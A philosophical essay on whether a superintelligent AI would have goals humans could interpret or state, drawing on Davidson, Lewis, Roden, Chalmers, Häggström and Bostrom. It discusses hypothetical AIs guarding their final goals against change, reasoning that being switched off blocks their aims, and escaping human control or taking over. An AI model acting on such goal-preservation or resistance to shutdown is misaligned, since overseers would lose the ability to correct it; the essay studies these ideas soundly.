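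Smallville is also an unusually easy case. Its designers built the agents to work the way common sense says people do, and they wrote the goals in English, so anyone who opens an agent's memory file can read what it is trying to do. A language model on its own has no such file. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models themselves represent the world internally and are disposed to act.

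Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the party invitations had no literal meaning, but the other agents still received them and the party still took shape.

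### The intentional stance and the thermostat

Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether a system has beliefs and desires that does not depend on how the system is built. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to predict it by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. In a passage quoted by List (2025) in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system by definition. Dennett does not count a machine's mindless parts against it, because he thinks our own parts are mindless too. He describes a human being as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a tiny robot that understands nothing.

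The obvious objection is that this test is too easy to pass, since even a thermostat has a belief and a desire if successful prediction is enough. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett answers that ascribing beliefs and desires has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat's wiring already explains its behaviour well. But the Smallville agent's many conversations that day would look unconnected if we didn't ascribe to it the goal of a party.

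But which explanation is better may depend on who needs it. A being that could calculate every step inside a neural network could predict what the network does without mentioning goals. List expects many people to feel that Dennett's test makes agency depend on the observer. He suggests asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Economists and historians have such reasons when they study people, and would have to replace most of their explanations if they stopped talking about choices. We can then take the success of these explanations as evidence that people are agents, without saying that agency consists in being easy to explain.

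The intentional stance may be the only practical way for humans to predict a superintelligence, because nobody could follow its calculations step by step. But Dennett's test combines two questions that we need to keep separate, whether a system has goals and whether humans can state them. If we can predict a system in detail by ascribing goals to it, the answer to both is yes. If we can't, it might have no goals, or it might have goals for which we lack the concepts. These two cases could look much the same to us, even if the system was pursuing a goal very skilfully.

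### A theory that may be false of humans too

Paul and Patricia Churchland questioned whether anyone has beliefs and desires. They regard everyday talk about the mind as a theory, usually called folk psychology, and think it may be false. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they later concluded did not exist. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires might also turn out not to exist, since folk psychology explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness and has barely improved since the ancient Greeks. This position is called eliminativism.

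If the Churchlands are right, a superintelligence would have no desires, but it could still be dangerous. Humans would have no desires either, and they have still built factories and driven other species to extinction. Eliminativism is more of a problem for predicting what a machine would do. People have applied folk psychology for thousands of years to other people, whose brains and lives are similar to their own. If it is only roughly right about humans, it could be badly wrong about a system whose brain and life are not like ours.

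In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) responds to worries of this kind by broadening the concepts of belief and desire. These are the standard examples of propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, such as wanting Australia to win a cricket series. Chalmers proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat may not believe or want anything, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees Fahrenheit and has the goal of making it 70. The content of these attitudes doesn't have to resemble a sentence either. A mouse may have something like a map of its surroundings, and the map can be right or wrong.

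Chalmers agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and he expects researchers to refine them. Even "goal" might be replaced by something more precise. But he thinks it is hard to explain either people or AI systems without some notion close to goals and models of the world. A description of a system's algorithm might allow more accurate predictions of its actions, but it might also be too complicated for humans to follow, and it would not explain why the system acted as it did.

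The remaining worry is that an AI's psychology might follow quite different principles from ours. Chalmers answers that at least one principle should carry over. If a system desires something, it will take actions it believes will bring that thing about. He calls this "plausibly constitutive" of belief and desire, meaning it is part of what these states are. Suppose someone says a machine wants tea, but its beliefs about how to get tea have no effect on what it does. It would be more sensible to conclude that it doesn't want tea than that it wants tea in an alien way.

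If this principle is true by definition, it applies to every system that has desires, but it doesn't show whether a particular system has any. We also can't use it to predict what a system will do until we know what the system wants and believes. Chalmers does not say that humans can always find this out. In a passage on "thought logging", his proposal for recording an AI system's attitudes over time, he allows for propositions that our language can't express. He says we might need new notation for them and even then might capture them imperfectly. So his answer gives some support to the claim that a superintelligence would have goals, but leaves open whether we could state them.

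The goals it supports are also very minimal. A thermostat has one, but it doesn't try to protect its power supply. To develop Bostrom's instrumental goals, a system must also represent possible futures, work out which actions lead to them, and choose its actions accordingly. None of this obviously requires consciousness, and Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence covers most of it. A superintelligence in his sense could certainly pursue a goal intelligently, but it wouldn't necessarily have a lasting goal of its own. It might plan brilliantly for whatever goal a user gave it and then stop.

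### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this possibility in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that a large collection of AI services could give people superhuman abilities, with each service doing a limited task such as designing a circuit or translating a text. Some of the services would help develop better ones, so progress could be very fast without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do what people want from a superintelligence without sharing a final goal.

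Drexler argued that people could have most of the benefits of a superintelligent agent without building one, though he did not claim that such an agent was impossible. If they took this route, Bostrom's step 1 would still be true, but there would be no single agent for steps 3 and 4 to describe. Bruiger also favours this approach. He thinks tools with a deliberately limited ability to improve themselves would be safer than one agent with every skill. A single agent may be simpler to use, but its makers have to get all of its goals right.

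Some later developments resemble Drexler's picture. Companies offer AI models as a service, users bring their own tasks, and much of the work ends when the task does. But the same general model now does many jobs that Drexler's scheme could have divided among specialised systems. People also widely use these models as language agents, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected because such agents were better at long-term planning than other AI systems. An agent that can plan a long task is commercially attractive because it needs less supervision.

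Turning a service into an agent also takes little work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Voyager, a program that plays the computer game Minecraft using GPT-4, a language model that people also used to answer questions and write code. In one sentence, its makers gave it a goal with no natural stopping point, which was to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible and "become the best Minecraft player in the world". When Voyager learns to make a new item, it saves the instructions and uses them to make more complicated items.

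Drexler's proposal has fared badly as a prediction that people would see little reason to build general agents, but it could still be used as a design. An agent that does one limited job and then stops is in some ways closer to Drexler's services than to the paperclip maximiser. But this resemblance depends on the model having no goals beyond the ones its users supply. Drexler's services could check one another's work if they were built separately. If one trained network runs most of them, any goal it picked up in training could be present in all the services it runs.

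## Could an agent's goals be beyond human interpretation?

If a network picked up a goal that its makers never intended, people would have to work out the goal from the network's behaviour and inner workings. Philosophers call the general form of this task radical interpretation, or finding out from scratch what an unknown agent believes, wants and means. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued that radical interpretation cannot fail completely, because if we could make no sense at all of a system, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs or desires. On this view, an agent whose goals we could not understand at all is close to a contradiction.

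### Davidson and the principle of charity

Suppose you and a companion see a ketch sail past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) Your companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks a difference in vocabulary is more plausible. You reach that explanation by assuming that your companion sees the boat much as you do.

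With a complete stranger, we have to assume much more. We can't tell what the stranger's sentences mean without knowing a good deal about what the stranger believes, and we can't discover those beliefs in any detail until we understand the sentences. Davidson suggests finding out which sentences the stranger accepts, and when, and assuming that most of them are true. If the stranger accepts a certain sentence only when it is raining, we try translating it as "It's raining". We could instead translate it as "It's dry" and suppose that the stranger is always wrong about the weather, but if we allowed mistakes like that everywhere, we would have no reason to prefer any translation to any other. Philosophers call the policy of counting others as mostly right the principle of charity, though Davidson thinks interpreters adopt it out of necessity rather than kindness, because it "is forced on us".

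The principle also covers desires. In *Mental Events*, Davidson says we look for an interpretation that makes the other person, by our standards, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". To the extent that we can't find a coherent pattern in someone's attitudes and actions, we give up the chance of treating them as a person.

We could identify a paperclip maximiser's goal even though it values nothing that we would call good. Suppose we came across one without knowing its goal. We would see it mine ore, make steel and bend wire, and we would assume that it knew what steel was and what its machines did. Given those beliefs, we would soon work out from the growing piles of paperclips what it was after. We would have to count it as consistent and well informed, but not as good. The philosopher Piers Rawling states the principle of charity in roughly this weaker form, requiring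 only that we interpret someone as largely rational and as having largely true beliefs, at least about their immediate surroundings. That version of the principle allows for many goals that no human has ever had.

One might object that our failure to interpret a system shows only our own limits. Davidson considers a short reply, that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. He believes this but thinks it needs an argument, because otherwise we would simply be decreeing that every language must be translatable into ours. So he asks what else could make something a language with concepts wholly foreign to our own. One proposal is that its speakers organise the world differently. Davidson responds that organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and if the speakers are organising the same objects as we are, we have a basis for translation.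 Another proposal is that their sentences fit the evidence of the senses. For Davidson, this just means that most of the sentences they accept are true, and he thinks we can't understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it.

Davidson also imagines reaching an alien language in stages. We can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating at all. People would have a similar problem if they asked one AI system to explain the goals of a more capable one, since they would need a way to check the explanation.

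Davidson's argument offers limited reassurance about superintelligence because it rules out only a total failure of interpretation. He accepts that one language may have a simple word for a class of things that no expression in another language picks out. We can recognise such a gap because we understand most of the rest of the language. So a superintelligence could agree with us about rocks, power stations and people's habits, but have a final goal that depends on a category we lack. Where the argument does apply, it gives us a reason only to withhold the word "agent", which would not help much if the system we could not interpret were dismantling our power stations.

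### Lewis and the physical facts

As Chalmers points out, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. *Radical Interpretation* (David Lewis, 1974) gives the interpreter every physical fact about an imaginary man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, and his whole physical history. The interpreter also knows how all these facts depend on one another, and must work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis used this all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts about a person settle the mental ones, not to give practical advice.

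The task is more realistic for an AI system. Chalmers notes that engineers can know nearly everything about the algorithm a network runs and can find out what it would do under different conditions. They still need a way to infer the network's goals from those facts.

Lewis thought that common sense supplies it. Everybody knows roughly how beliefs, desires and actions fit together, and he turned this knowledge into six constraints on an interpretation of Karl. Four of them concern Karl's language. The other two bear directly on his goals:

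- Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, then raising it should have had the highest expected utility of all the things he could have done at that moment. (The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible result, weighted by how likely Karl thinks that result is.)
- Karl should believe what we would have believed in his place, and desire what we would have desired. This is Lewis's version of the principle of charity.

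The constraint about reasons rules out few interpretations by itself. Someone who takes an umbrella probably wants to stay dry, but she might instead want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Both interpretations give her a good reason to take it. Charity rules out the second interpretation, because a person who had often seen umbrellas in use would not believe that they attract rain.

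Lewis makes charity more exact. A single method of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A single set of basic values should also yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. The match is only rough because training affects how people reason and what they value; Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example.

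With a superintelligence, the part about beliefs should work fairly well, since a system that excels at prediction must have some reliable way of learning from evidence. But if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, we have no reason to expect the system's basic values to be anything like ours. Without that assumption, an interpreter would have less to go on in telling one possible goal from another. Lewis did not promise that interpretation would always succeed. He expected the problem to have a solution "within the limits of human possibility", and he allowed that Karl might have no beliefs or desires at all.

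### Roden's self-altering agent

*The Disconnection Thesis*, by the philosopher David Roden (2013), asks what the technological descendants of humanity might be like. Roden treats people and their technology as one system, which he calls the Wide Human. It includes mobile phones, farm animals and toothbrushes, because they depend on the system and contribute to it. According to the disconnection thesis, something becomes posthuman when it originates in this system but starts to act outside it, for purposes that humans did not set. A discarded phone is not posthuman, because it no longer does anything.

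This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. They might be more intelligent than people, or they might have abilities we have no concepts for and lack some of ours. Roden suggests, for example, that minds might share thoughts directly, in a rich form that isn't language. Such minds might then lose the ability to have thoughts that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white.

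Roden's most extreme example is an agent he calls "hyperplastic". It can make changes as fine as it likes to any part of itself and remain an agent that can make further changes. *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* gives the example of an agent for whom the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of therapy to get rid of the association. A hyperplastic agent finds the circuits that store the memories and changes the connections so that thinking of milk no longer activates them.

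So far this sounds like a convenience. But the agent would also want to know what else the change would do. The same circuits might play some part in its other beliefs and desires, and it would need a way to get from a description of its new wiring to a description of its new state of mind. Roden argues that it could not have one. He borrows a premise from Davidson, who held that every mental event is also a physical event but that no strict laws connect the two kinds of description. When we ascribe a belief to someone, we have to consider how it fits with everything else they think and do, and we may revise it as we learn more. Nothing in physics corresponds to this. Roden's argument then runs as follows:

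1. No strict laws connect an agent's physical states with its beliefs and desires.
2. A hyperplastic agent therefore can't reliably infer, from a planned change to its structure, what it will believe or want afterwards.
3. Rough generalisations from its earlier changes won't help, because they held for a design that it may since have altered.
4. It can't even assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it. Its next alteration might remove the belief, however good the evidence.
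5. Talk of beliefs and desires is therefore useless to it for predicting itself. The same goes for anyone else who tries to predict it, human or hyperplastic.
6. Radical interpretation depends on charity, which is a principle about beliefs and desires. So nobody could interpret such an agent.

Roden supposes that the agent's changes to itself would be guided by what he calls an Agenda, which would include staying alive, remaining hyperplastic, and whatever else it was trying to achieve. But he argues that the agent could not write the Agenda in terms of beliefs or values, because it could not tell which physical changes would satisfy such an Agenda. It would have to use terms that it could check against its own physical make-up.

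### Would such an agent really be unpredictable?

The second claim does not follow from the first. Davidson denied only that there are strict psychological laws, meaning laws so detailed that adding more detail would not remove any exceptions. In *Mental Events*, he says that if a certain kind of mental event has usually accompanied a certain kind of physical event, that is often a good reason to expect it to do so again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* confirms that he accepted psychological generalisations that hold "all things being equal". Even if there are no strict psychological laws, people can predict one another well enough to arrange a meeting.

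The argument therefore depends mainly on the third step, which in turn depends on how much the agent actually changes. Even if strict laws existed, an agent that rebuilt itself completely every hour would be very hard to interpret unless somebody knew those laws. But an agent that adjusted a few connections a year might be no harder to predict than a person. Roden's definition covers only what the agent *can* do. People can also do things that change their minds without evidence, such as taking drugs or joining a sect, and we still predict their behaviour by considering how likely they are to do such things.

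The agent could also find out what a change would do without knowing any laws. If it were software, it could copy itself, change the copy, and watch how the copy behaved. If the result was bad, it could go back to an earlier version. Davidson himself held that two events alike in every physical respect are alike in every mental respect. So exactly restoring an earlier physical state should also restore the earlier mental state, provided that nothing relevant in the surroundings had changed. Roden could answer that the agent would have to interpret the copy, and that the copy might alter itself again after the test. This makes careful testing difficult, but it doesn't show that interpretation is impossible in principle.

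If the agent plans far ahead, Bostrom's argument about protecting final goals also gives it a reason not to change itself too freely. Roden would answer that the agent can't protect a desire that it can't identify in its own circuits. But an Agenda need not mention desires. Suppose the agent is trying to make as many paperclips as possible. Bending wire into paperclips is a physical movement, and Davidson's premise doesn't limit the prediction of physical movements. The agent could therefore check each new design by predicting what it would produce, without attributing desires to it. Humans could do the same, and they could still understand the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

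So even if Roden's premises are true, they show at most that a hyperplastic agent would have no use for our ordinary talk of belief and desire, not that its goals would be unintelligible. The broader notion of a goal that Chalmers applies to thermostats could still fit the agent. But humans might be unable to use an Agenda stated in physical terms. It might be a list of acceptable ranges for billions of connections, with no simple summary such as "make paperclips."

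In the later *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) argues that what a state means in one individual depends on what it normally does in others of the same kind. His example is a mass-produced pocket calculator. In the working machines, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494. A defective machine in that state stores the same number, even if the defect keeps the state from having its usual effects. Something similar may be true of people, so Karl could desire fame even if the state that normally amounts to that desire worked oddly in him.

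A hyperplastic agent might not belong to any kind in this sense, since no other agent need share its design, and its own design might have changed since last week. Lewis considered a milder version of this problem. He wrote that if people's brains differed enough, we might have to interpret each person separately. He also thought that when it is unclear what kind someone belongs to, their attitudes may be partly indeterminate. By his standards, then, we might be able to answer some questions about a hyperplastic agent's goals but have to leave others open.

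Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit and uses it to warn that our ideas about agents may fit only creatures fairly like ourselves. He doesn't predict that anyone will build a hyperplastic agent, and he accepts that there may be nothing close to one in a world like ours.

### Agents that nobody could recognise

Roden admits that his position leads to a paradox, which he sets out as an exchange between Scylla and Charybdis, two sea monsters from Greek myth. Scylla maintains that hyperplastic agents are agents although nobody could recognise them as such, so the concept of an agent covers more than we can recognise. Charybdis finds this absurd, because a concept can't cover things to which it doesn't apply. Davidson's argument supports Charybdis's view that a system isn't an agent if nothing about it would ever justify calling it one.

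Roden replies that Charybdis is incomplete, because if an agent is whatever an interpreter could recognise as one, we need to know who the interpreter is. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden takes this point from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who raised it against Dennett's intentional stance. Interpreting is something an agent does, so an account of agency in terms of interpretation has to explain the interpreter too. Brandom explains interpreters as members of a community who give one another reasons and hold one another to shared rules. Roden thinks this raises the same problem again, because someone has to judge whether a group's behaviour counts as following a rule.

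His objection matters even to someone who doesn't accept the rest of his philosophy. "Interpretable" might mean interpretable by humans, but then whether an agent elsewhere in the universe has goals would depend on our abilities, which would be strange. It might instead mean interpretable by an ideal interpreter with unlimited intelligence. In that case perhaps every agent is interpretable, but humans still might not be able to understand a superintelligence.

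Scylla's position is also less odd than it sounds. We can understand the idea of a planet too far away for anyone ever to detect, and we can likewise understand the idea of a system that keeps steering towards one kind of outcome when nobody can see what the outcomes have in common. The comparison works less well for a fully hyperplastic agent. Our usual tests for planets would work on the distant planet if we could travel there, but Roden supposes that our usual tests for agents would fail however close we came.

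Roden's own solution is to stop looking for tests in advance. He had earlier proposed a very minimal definition of an agent, as a system that maintains itself and can use its surroundings to do so. But he comes to think that even this may be too narrow, because a hyperplastic agent might have no fixed structure to maintain. He concludes that people can find out what posthumans are like only by making them or becoming them. This is consistent, but it would be a dangerous way to learn about a superintelligence. If Bostrom is right that the first one could quickly gain enough power to shape the future, people might learn what it was trying to do only when they could no longer stop it.

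### When several sets of goals fit equally well

Even a perfectly stable agent might be open to more than one interpretation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no uniquely correct way to translate a language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the same holds for what people believe. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses this argument to challenge Chalmers's proposal to keep a running log of an AI system's beliefs and goals. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and goals satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there may be no single correct log, and the entries would depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

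A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI system that manages a town's spending always puts a certain sum into flood defences. Perhaps it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood and counts a flood as a loss of 20 units. Or perhaps it thinks the chance is 20 per cent and counts a flood as a loss of only 10. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives 2 in both cases. If all the system's choices depend on that product alone, no choice it makes will show how much it minds floods. (Mathematical results on inferring goals from behaviour make this kind of problem precise.)

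Looking inside the network may help. If part of it tracks how likely floods are, that part's state should rise and fall with the weather forecast, and an engineer might be able to read off the system's estimate. Chalmers describes two sorts of evidence about what an internal state represents, namely what it carries information about and what the system uses it for. The link with the forecast is evidence of the first sort, and the system's choices about flood defences are evidence of the second. He notes that theories based only on use often leave several answers open, which is one reason philosophers increasingly combine the two.

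It is disputed whether all this evidence would ever leave exactly one answer. Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy is unavoidable. A compulsive thief's desires may be so confused that no interpretation satisfies all the constraints, and several imperfect ones do about equally well. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this his credo and offered no proof. His conviction is easier to share about humans, because we can assume that their basic values are somewhat like our own. We can't assume this about a superintelligence, so ties seem more likely. The conference abstract leaves Chalmers two options. He can find stricter constraints that single out one interpretation, or he can give up the idea that a system's goals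 are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it.

Even when interpretations tie, people may still learn something about a system's goals. In the *Postscripts*, Lewis suggests that if several interpretations of Karl are equally good, we might ascribe to him only what they have in common. Suppose interpreters can't tell whether a system is trying to make paperclips or to calculate the decimals of pi. It needs electricity on either interpretation, so they can expect it to seek electricity. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supports this kind of prediction. But if one interpretation implies that the system cares about people and another implies that it doesn't, the method can't tell people whether it cares about them, which is what matters most to them.

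### Three ways of failing to understand a goal

People who say that a superintelligence's goals might be beyond human understanding may mean that we lack a concept needed to understand them, that the goals are too complicated, or that there is no fact about which goals the system has.

If we lack a concept, the system has a definite goal that we can't put into words. Davidson's argument allows for this, provided that we understand enough of the rest. Lewis allowed for it too, noting in a footnote that perhaps no language can describe all the shapes and tunes that figure in a person's attitudes. Sometimes people can fill such a gap. Einstein's theory of relativity changed what physicists mean by "at the same time", and students now learn the new concept in a language that once had no word for it. But Davidson's argument doesn't guarantee that humans could learn every concept a superintelligence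 might use.

A goal might be too complicated for people to grasp even if every concept in it were familiar. It might rank outcomes by ten thousand considerations, each easy to explain, with exceptions that depend on one another. People could write such a goal down but could not keep it in mind, and they would need a computer to work out what it implied. A short summary might still be good enough for many purposes. A simple goal can also be pursued by complicated means. Roden describes an economy from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* in which software agents trade too fast for any human mind to follow, but the purpose of the trading, to allocate resources, is easy to state.

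If there is no fact about which goal the system has, more time, better instruments or greater intelligence would not settle the question, and the system could not tell us either. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals could still apply, but only as far as the equally good interpretations agree.

These failures should look different to someone who keeps trying to predict the system. If we lack a concept needed to describe the goal, every goal we can state will eventually give wrong predictions, and adding detail will help only a little. If the goal is too complicated, longer descriptions should give better predictions. If there is no fact about which goal the system has, several different descriptions will predict its behavior equally well, and no further test will separate them. But telling these patterns apart takes many observations, which would be of little use if the system's goal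 changed while people were still collecting them.

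## Would a superintelligence keep a goal that humans can state?

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to change its final goal only in special circumstances. If he is right, a machine that starts with the goal of making paperclips will still have that goal when it is far more intelligent than its makers, so anyone who knew the goal at the start will know it later. Otherwise, people could state a machine's goal correctly when they switch it on and not know what its goal is a year later.

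### When an agent would change its goal

An agent judges its options by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching to ecosystems would result in fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its current goal. The argument covers only final goals, since an agent will drop an instrumental goal whenever it finds a better means to its final goal.

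This gives the agent a reason to keep its goal, but having a reason doesn't guarantee success. A network that goes on learning from experience might drift without noticing, or might not know which of its connections to protect. (Roden's self-altering agent has an extreme form of this problem.)

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goal on purpose. An agent that is losing good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of a bargain could adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let others check that it had. An agent might also change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. Its present goal might be partly about its own goals, as when someone wants to become moved by compassion. Finally, goals take up memory and computing time, so an agent might delete a part of its goal that will hardly ever make a difference.

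Bargaining may be the most important of these. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong version of Bostrom's thesis, in which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, in which each such pair is possible in at least one environment. They think bargaining gives counterexamples only to the strong version. In a blog post, *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020), Häggström quotes the paper's suggestion that machines in very competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function, the one that best influences other agents.

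Häggström's own example is an ultimatum. A more powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. If the maximiser adopts the same goal, the machine will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If the maximiser refuses, the machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

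In all these cases the old goal explains the change, so someone who knew the old goal and the situation could in principle have predicted the new one. Bargaining should favour goals that others can read, although those others may be machines rather than humans. Deleting parts of a goal to save memory is more worrying, because the part that covers a rare emergency may be the part the makers cared about most.

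### Would a general intelligence think better of it?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that a machine could escape human control, which would take general intelligence, covering everything people can do with their minds. Its second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different senses, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if they use the same sense. They accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

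Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at Go. Bostrom's followers readily suppose it might realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise "the relevance of reflecting on goals". A machine that can reason about ethics better than any human should surely notice that killing everyone for the sake of a board game is wrong.

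Häggström replies by going through the four ways Müller and Cannon listed in which such a machine might fail to change course. He rejects the idea that it would be unable to reflect on its goals, since people can do that and a superintelligence by definition can do what people can. He also rejects the idea that it could revise its goal but keep acting on the old one, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open whether it might be able to reflect on its final goal but seldom do so. He notes that people seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, but that extrapolating from this to a superintelligence would be a wild guess. The remaining possibility is that the machine would reflect and then keep its goal. He thinks this would nearly always happen, for the same reason the paperclip maximiser kept its goal.

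He also denies that the Go machine would be missing a truth, although he accepts that intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. Müller and Cannon suggest that the machine should be able to realise that killing all humans "has negative utility". If negative utility means fewer games won, the claim is false, other things being equal. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can accept the claim and not care.

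Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom defines superintelligence broadly and intelligence narrowly. But a superintelligence could meet the broad definition by excelling at ethical reasoning, and this wouldn't by itself give it a motive to be ethical, just as a novelist can understand a miser without wanting money.

Häggström himself points out a weaker spot in his defence. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than office supplies and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a goal worthier by some deeper measure. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes part of what he was defending, that stable final goals are possible.

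The answer also makes a machine harder to predict. Suppose engineers watch one make paperclips for ten years, and then it abruptly starts doing something else. On Häggström's account, its final goal never changed, and the engineers had misidentified it. To identify it correctly, they would have needed to know the machine's deeper measure of worth, which may have had no visible effect in those ten years. So people may have to revise the goal they ascribe to a machine even if its final goal is perfectly stable.

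### Goals that have to be learned

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that "make as many paperclips as possible", which everyone in that exchange treats as a definite goal, leaves a lot open. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, would snap at once, or exists only in a computer simulation. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine will need to leave some paper to clip and some people to clip it, which makes the machine much less threatening. Programmers could settle a few of these questions in advance, but not all of them. Petersen infers that a machine with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal is, as Bostrom already accepts for human values.

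People seem to learn *final* goals, but it is hard to see how they could. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If a machine corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along, as Häggström told Lindenfors. If it has no standard, it has only swapped one goal for another. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Still, when Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value cheer over money, we think his values have improved. One could insist that he had always wanted happiness and merely found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that no sharp line separates finding the means from working out what the goal is.

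Petersen's solution is that an agent can learn a final goal by making its beliefs and desires cohere. Coherence limits which goals the agent can have, but it is too formal to count as a goal itself. For example, a machine can't coherently both require and forbid paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, or aim to make them from a material it believes doesn't exist.

Petersen then tries to get from coherence to ethics, starting from the claim that an agent should plan consistently with its future self. He borrows a character called Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful operations for Tuesdays to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she looks less like one person with an odd goal than like someone whose goals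 change twice a week. Software that can copy itself has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant with the same goal, so the machine should treat both alike. Petersen thinks it should also consider the people who made it to further *their* goals. It would see why they wanted paperclips, and would settle on making useful ones. Those people's goals are connected to other people's, so the machine would end up reasoning about everyone's goals together, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethics is.

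Petersen's step from a machine's successors to its predecessors is doubtful. A machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will be making paperclips after it has gone, but it has no such reason to care what its predecessors wanted. Their wishes are good evidence of what "paperclip" was supposed to mean, but the machine will use that evidence only if its goal already includes doing what they meant. Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and he admits that his argument doesn't apply to a machine with a simple goal. For example, programmers might be able to specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to exact tolerances, and tell the machine to make as many as it can.

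His starting point holds despite these doubts. If a goal's details have to be filled in after the machine starts running, people can state the goal in one sentence without knowing what the machine will eventually take it to require. Someone buying paperclips never has to decide whether a 20-nanometre one counts, but a machine trying to make as many as possible will soon have to, because tiny paperclips use less steel.

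### Values nobody has thought of

In Petersen's account, the machine fills in its goal with human purposes. In *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Tim Mulgan considers a less comfortable source for the machine's goals. He takes one view from Hume, that learning about the world may show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. On the view he takes from Kant, some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

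Mulgan suggests one way this could happen. A rational agent will pursue any goal better if it understands the world, and a superintelligence won't be satisfied with our understanding. It might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or a reason why the universe exists, and this knowledge might lead any rational agent to give up its earlier goals. Mulgan writes that until we understand the universe ourselves, we can't be confident that there is no such thing to discover.

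Mulgan warns that this might not be good news. A superintelligence might find a God to whom humans are irrelevant, though we tend to imagine one who cares about us. A machine carefully designed to be friendly might then set humans aside, with regret, for a higher purpose. Trying to make the machine friendly might add to this danger. Mulgan thinks a reliably friendly machine must understand what it is like to have goals and relationships, and so must be a rational agent of the kind whose values would converge. A cruder machine could be extremely effective without being open to persuasion about its goals.

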